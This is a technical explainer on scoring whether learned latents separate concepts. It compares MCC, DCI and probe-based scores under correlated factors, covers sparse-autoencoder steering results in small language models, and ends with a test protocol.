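| | Suits | Can "bird but not animal" occur? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated tree | properties that only some types have | no, if "bird" is a branch under "animal" | someone must supply or learn the tree |
| Shared variable with several values | subtypes that exclude one another | no | "animal" has no setting of its own |
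| Overlapping readouts | reading concepts from an existing model | yes, as conflicting scores | the concepts cannot all be set separately |

A gated tree is the best choice when many properties depend on type. If someone changes an eagle into a lorry, the wing colour property is turned off. If someone changes a dog into a bird, the designer has to provide a default wing colour or draw one at random, because the dog had none. The tree also requires a single order of choices, which is awkward for overlapping categories such as "pet" and "bird".

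The shared variable is simpler if there are few conditional properties. In the 1,000-picture example, it is "kind", and the score for "animal" is

$$P(\text{animal}) = P(\text{bird}) + P(\text{dog}) + P(\text{other animal}).$$

Every bird is an animal, so "animal" can never score lower than "bird". If a blurred picture shows either a bird or a dog, "bird" and "dog" might each score 0.5 while "animal" scores 1. Setting "animal" to yes rules out vehicles but does not determine which kind of animal is shown.

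Overlapping readouts are the practical choice for a large model that someone else has trained. Each concept gets its own classifier, trained on labelled examples, and the directions for "bird" and "animal" may overlap, as they do in Park and colleagues' theory. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests, no autoencoder's latents performed as well as simple classifiers of this kind. Someone using an autoencoder can combine several latents to detect "animal", but needs labelled examples to find the ones that have absorbed it. Separate classifiers can contradict each other by scoring "bird" higher than "animal", so it helps to check how often this happens.

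## Measuring whether the concepts were separated

Researchers usually report a score between 0 and 1 as evidence that a model has separated its concepts. The score compares the model's latents with the true factors. According to *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of these scores, all of them assume that the factors are independent. If the factors are correlated or redundant, some scores rate latents that mix the factors almost as highly as latents that match them exactly, and others penalize latents that match exactly.

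### Three common scores

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) starts from the correlation between every latent and every factor, ignoring signs. It pairs each factor with a different latent so that the correlations add up to as much as possible, then averages them over the $d$ factors:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac1d\,\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^d \big|\text{corr}(c_i, z_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where $\pi$ stands for the choice of pairs. The score assumes that each factor has one latent, and that a latent correlates with a factor only if it represents that factor. A version based on ranks also gives 1 to latents that follow their factors along a rising curve.

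The *DCI disentanglement score* takes four steps:

1. Train a predictor of each factor from all the latents, and record how important latent $i$ is for factor $j$. In a linear regression, this can be the size of the weight.
2. Divide each latent's importances by their sum, which gives shares $p_{ij}$.
3. Compute $D_i = 1 + \sum_j p_{ij}\log_d p_{ij}$. This is 1 if the latent matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.
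4. Average the $D_i$, giving more weight to latents with more total importance.

The DCI disentanglement score assumes that a predictor of a factor will use a latent only if the latent represents that factor. A companion score, completeness, makes the same calculation for each factor across the latents.

The third score is the *explained variance* ($R^2$) of a linear probe, a linear regression that predicts a factor from all the latents. It shows whether the information is present and easy to read. It does not require independent factors, but it cannot detect mixing, because the regression can undo any reversible linear mixture.

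Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering causal or independent factors. Of these, 25 used the MCC, nine used $R^2$ and two used DCI.

Take two factors $a$ and $b$ with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and the latents $z_1 = 3a+2b$ and $z_2 = 2a+3b$. The correlation between $a$ and $z_1$ is

$$\frac{3+2\rho}{\sqrt{13+12\rho}},$$

and $b$ has the same correlation with $z_2$. The MCC is therefore 0.83 if the factors are independent and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.9. For DCI, the regression finds $a = (3z_1 - 2z_2)/5$ and $b = (3z_2 - 2z_1)/5$. Each latent's importances have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a score of only 0.03.

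| Latents | MCC, independent factors | MCC, correlation 0.9 | DCI | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $3a+2b$ and $2a+3b$ | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| $a+b$ and $a-b$ | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Even when the factors are independent, the same mixture scores 0.83 on one measure and 0.03 on another, so a score of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

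### Correlation can push a score either way

Joshi and colleagues propose that a score should depend only on how the encoder turns factors into latents, and not on how the factors correlate. The MCC fails this requirement. They state as a proposition that the MCC of linearly mixed latents approaches 1 as the correlation between factors approaches 1 or −1. In their tests, mixed latents had an MCC as high as 0.97.

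The last row of the table is a counterexample to the proposition as stated. The latents $a+b$ and $a-b$ are a 45-degree rotation of the factors (up to scale), and their MCC is

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}}\right),$$

which falls towards 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1. The proof covers only latents of the form $a+\varepsilon b$ and $\varepsilon a+b$, with $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1. The first mixture has this form, with $\varepsilon = 2/3$, but the rotation does not.

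When $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, $3a+2b$ is nearly $5a$, so it correlates almost perfectly with $a$. But $a-b$ is nearly zero, and its remaining variation is almost uncorrelated with either factor. As the correlation between the factors approaches 1, the MCC therefore approaches 1 unless the two weights in some latent cancel, as they do in $a-b$. Träuble and colleagues found that the latents in their VAEs were roughly sums and differences of the factors. For such models the MCC is too low rather than too high.

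The score also depends on the rule for pairing latents with factors. When $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.9, allowing them to share a latent pairs both with $a+b$ and raises the score from 0.60 to 0.97.

The variance that a single latent explains can also mislead when factors are correlated. If foot length and body height have a correlation of 0.8, a latent that measures foot length exactly explains 64% of the variance in height. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, simulated three correlated factors and trained a latent that should measure only the first. They then mixed the other two factors into it. The original latent explained 75% and 80% of the variance in the other two factors, while the mixed one explained only 54% and 66%. Anyone who used low figures for the other factors as evidence of purity would have chosen the mixed latent.

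### Redundant factors, extra latents and noise

If one factor follows from others, a model can omit it without losing information. A good score would not fall in that case, but would fall if any other factor were missing. Joshi and colleagues tested this with ten factors and latents that each copied one factor exactly. The MCC stayed at 1 however many factors were missing, because it was computed only from the matched pairs. For DCI, they prove that omitted factors drop out of the weighted average when there is enough data, although the score declined in their experiment.

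$R^2$ did better. With independent factors, it fell in proportion to the number omitted. When one factor was the cube of another, omitting the cube barely lowered $R^2$, which is the correct result. But when a factor depended on two others together, omitting it lowered $R^2$ and DCI as though information had been lost, while the MCC stayed at 1 as before. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current score detects redundancy among several factors.

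That conclusion doesn't hold for sums. In the 1,000 pictures, "animal" equals "bird" plus "dog", so a linear probe given exact latents for "bird" and "dog" predicts "animal" perfectly. The difficulty arises with relationships such as voltage equalling current times resistance. If $a$ and $b$ are independent with mean zero, their product is uncorrelated with each of them, and a linear probe can't compute it from them.

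DCI can also penalise a perfect encoder for redundancy. Suppose a model has one latent that exactly encodes the temperature in Celsius and another that exactly encodes it in Fahrenheit. A predictor of the temperature on either scale can use either latent, and if it divides importance equally between them, both latents score 0.

Extra latents cause other errors. If a model stores an angle as a sine and a cosine, as with the days of the week on a circle, neither latent alone matches the angle. The MCC was about 0.85 with two latents per factor and 0.65 with ten, even though the latents determined every factor, while DCI correctly stayed near 1. But for linear mixtures, DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to 0.80 with ten, so a high DCI score for a large sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that it separated the concepts.

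Finally, a search through many latents will find some that match a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many latents as samples. With $m$ latents and $n$ samples, they estimate that noise will score at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

They say that the ratio $m/n$ governs the problem, but the formula shows that the sample size also matters separately. The value they print beside the 0.83 is 0.48, which corresponds to 10 latents and 20 samples. With 500 latents and 1,000 samples, the ratio is the same but the formula gives 0.11. The 0.83 therefore illustrates the risk of very small samples. For 4,096 latents and 300 samples, a plausible size for a study of a language model, the formula gives 0.24, which is still high enough to make a score of 0.4 unimpressive.

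### Measures for dependent factors

A better approach is to hold the other factors fixed. Yao and colleagues test, for each latent and each factor, whether the two are still dependent once all the other factors are known. They then count the disagreements between the results and the pattern the model is supposed to have. This count, called T-MEX, should be close to zero. It averaged 0.12 out of a possible 3 for their good latent and 2.00 for the spoiled one.

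T-MEX counts mistakes without measuring their size, so with enough data a trivial impurity counts as much as a serious one. For linear mixtures, a simple regression can measure the size by predicting each latent from all the factors together, rather than the factors from the latents. For $z_1 = 3a+2b$, the weights are 3 and 2 however strongly $a$ and $b$ are correlated, which is the invariance that Joshi and colleagues ask for. But a strong correlation makes the weights harder to estimate. At a correlation of 0.9, their standard errors are 2.3 times as large as with independent factors.

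Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, use information instead. For a latent $z_j$ and a factor $c_i$, they define

$$\text{minimality} = \frac{I(z_j;c_i)}{I(z_j;x)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{I(z_j;c_i)}{I(c_i;x)}.$$

Minimality, which corresponds to purity, is the share of a latent's information that concerns a given factor. Sufficiency, which corresponds to prediction, is the share of the factor's information that the latent contains. Almudévar and Ortega estimate both by sorting continuous values into bins, which becomes impractical for blocks of many latents. Their summary scores match each latent with the factor that fits it best, but a latent named after a factor should be scored against that factor.

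Exact latents score 1 on both measures, however strongly the factors depend on each other. A latent named "bird" that also records whether the thing flies, with a different value for each of the four combinations, carries 1.28 bits in the 1,000 pictures. Of these, 0.97 concern "bird", so the latent's minimality is 0.76. If "bird" and "flies" were each as common as they are in these pictures but independent, the same latent would carry 1.93 bits and its minimality would be 0.50.

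Almudévar and Ortega argue that the score should rise with dependence if the mixing stays the same, because when most birds fly, recording "flies" adds little information to a latent for "bird". Joshi and colleagues want the score to stay constant. The two requirements suit different purposes. Minimality measures how much extra information a latent carries in a particular collection. Someone who expects the correlation to change needs to know what the encoder does, and a score that falls from 0.76 to 0.50 without any change in the encoder doesn't show that.

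To check their measures on trained networks, Almudévar and Ortega compared 36 encoders on each of three sets of simple pictures. Sufficiency tracked how accurately a classifier could predict each factor from a single latent. This relationship held as the factors became more dependent, while the older scores' relationship with accuracy weakened sharply. This is only modest support, since sufficiency and single-latent accuracy are nearly the same measurement. A more informative result is that minimality tracked a separate measure of whether a latent stays the same when other factors are forced to change.

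Another option is to measure the effect of changing a latent. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) distinguishes two properties. A latent is *consistent* if its factor stays the same whenever the latent does, and *restrictive* if changing only the latent leaves all other factors unchanged. Neither property depends on whether the factors are statistically independent. Restrictiveness is close to separate control, which no score based on reading the latents can establish.

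An average over many factors can hide one badly mixed pair, as the scores did in Träuble and colleagues' experiment. A table with one row per latent and one column per concept is therefore better.

### Removing or reversing the correlation in the test data

The simplest way to find out whether a latent relies on a correlation is to test it where the correlation is absent. Suppose a latent named "flies" in fact copies "bird". It is right for 94% of the 1,000 pictures, but for 50% of a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations. If the test set reverses the pattern, so that flightless birds and flying vehicles make up 94% of the pictures, it is right for 6%. Funke and colleagues used changes like these to compare their training methods.

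Balancing the test data so that the factors are independent also corrects the MCC. The mixture $3a+2b$ and $2a+3b$ then scores 0.83 again, however correlated the factors were in training.

Rare combinations limit how precisely separation can be measured. The collection has only 20 pictures of flying vehicles. If a latent classifies 80% of such pictures correctly, an estimate from 20 of them has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and holding out all 20 would leave none for training. Reweighting the pictures doesn't help, because it only gives the same 20 more weight. A standard error of five points requires 64 pictures of each combination, so someone will probably have to collect or draw more pictures.

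Labelling mistakes can also make up a large share of the rare combinations. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of the 580 flightless vehicles and dogs as flying, they add about six pictures to the 20 real cases. More than a fifth of the apparent exceptions are then errors, and a latent that doesn't match the labels on those pictures may be correct.

None of this works when two concepts are linked by definition. Since every bird is an animal, "bird" and "animal" can be independent only in a test set that contains either no birds or nothing but animals. One of the two concepts would then never vary, so the test would provide no information about it. Reversing the dependence is impossible for the same reason.

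T-MEX fails here too. If "animal", "bird" and "dog" are the only factors in the 1,000 pictures, any two of them determine the third. Once those two are known, the third cannot vary, so no test can find that a latent depends on it. Exact latents therefore get three disagreements with the expected pattern, the same number as completely scrambled ones.

Two narrower tests are still possible for "bird" and "animal". The "animal" latent should not change between birds and other animals, and the "bird" latent should not change between non-bird animals and vehicles. Latents that match the concepts exactly pass both tests, while an "animal" latent that responds more strongly to birds fails the first. But passing both tests shows only that the concepts can be read separately.

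### Known concepts in language models

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared reading and control in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, so they knew the correct labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To correlate two concepts, they repeated sentences with a chosen combination, such as positive sentences about science. The correlation ranged from 0 to 1. The concepts were always uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences.

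They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the models' activations, along with linear probes that used labels. One kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the difference between the activations for two sentences. For each value of a concept, such as "science", they found the latent that correlated best with it in training and measured the correlation again on the test sentences. Several concepts could share a latent, but because the concepts are uncorrelated in the test set, sharing doesn't inflate the score as it did for $a+b$.

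Probes did best until the training correlation exceeded 0.9. Their scores held steady up to 0.5 and then declined, while the shift autoencoder's scores barely changed even at 1. The autoencoders had high DCI disentanglement but low completeness, meaning most latents concerned a single concept but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe generally needed about ten latents before its accuracy levelled off.

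Judging by these scores, changing one latent should affect one concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering, or overwriting a latent while the model processes a sentence. They set the best latent for each concept value to five times its maximum and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log odds of every concept value changed. *Selectivity* is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes to all the other concepts. The table gives the averages at two training correlations.

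| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-k (fixed number of active latents) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects together exceeded the intended effect. But the measure is strict, because it adds up the changes to between seven and nine other values. A selectivity of 0.25 means the intended change was about twice as large as the average side effect. The best individual latents had much higher selectivity, up to 1.29.

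Selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. Correlated training data therefore cannot be the main reason steering one latent changed several concepts.

Interactions between latents don't explain it either. When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00). Both results can hold, as in the mixture $3a+2b$ and $2a+3b$, where changes to the two latents add up but each of them changes both $a$ and $b$.

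Some of the side effects may come from the test itself. Five times the maximum is far outside a latent's normal range, and the probes' outputs on such unusual activations may not reflect the text the model would write. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the latents that best detect a concept in the input are often not the ones that control it in the output. But this supports their main conclusion that a latent that detects a concept well may still be a poor way to change it.

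### A test protocol

A claim to have one latent per concept needs separate evidence for prediction, purity and control. The following protocol collects it.

1. *Hold out the data before training.* Keep a random test set with the usual correlations. For each strongly correlated pair, keep a second set with about 64 pictures of every possible combination, and check their labels by hand. If the model is supposed to handle new combinations, leave one, such as flightless birds, out of training completely. Use a further set to match latents to concepts, choose thresholds and fit probes, so that none of these choices depends on the final test data.

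2. *Run baselines.* Score random latents, with the same numbers of latents and samples, to find the level that chance produces. Predict each concept from the labels of the others, since a "flies" latent that is right 94% of the time has done no better than copying "bird". Train an ordinary probe for each concept to see how much of it is readable at all. Finally, mix the model's latents on purpose, for example by rotating two of them by 45 degrees, and confirm that the scores get worse. If they don't, they can't detect the problem.

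3. *Report the scores together.* Give each latent's accuracy for every combination of correlated concepts, and the explained variance of a probe that reads all the latents. Add the weights from predicting each latent from all the concepts, leaving out any concept that the others determine. Estimate minimality as well, since a latent may contain information, such as the background colour, that no concept label covers.

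4. *Change one latent at a time.* Decode the result, and have people or separately trained classifiers judge every concept, not only the intended one. Repeat this with changes of several sizes, within the latent's normal range.

5. *Treat definitional links separately.* Run the two narrower tests, count how often "bird" scores higher than "animal", and make no claim of separate control.

For vague concepts, step 3 should measure accuracy as agreement with the chosen target, such as the share of annotators who call an object "large". Clear and borderline cases need separate results, because a latent can match the target for every lorry and sparrow and still be useless for medium-sized dogs.

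| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts the concept well, but the concept's own latent does not | the information is spread over several latents or mixed with other concepts |
| The latent is accurate on common combinations and poor on rare ones | it relies on a correlated concept |
| The score is close to that of random latents | there are too few samples, or the latent has learned nothing |
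| The latent is accurate on every combination, but its minimality is low | it contains information beyond its concept |
| All the reading scores are good, but changing the latent moves several concepts | the decoder or later layers use the latent for more than its name suggests |
| The weights are unstable or impossible to calculate | some concepts are redundant or almost so |
| "Bird" often scores higher than "animal" | the model has learned the two concepts without the link between them |
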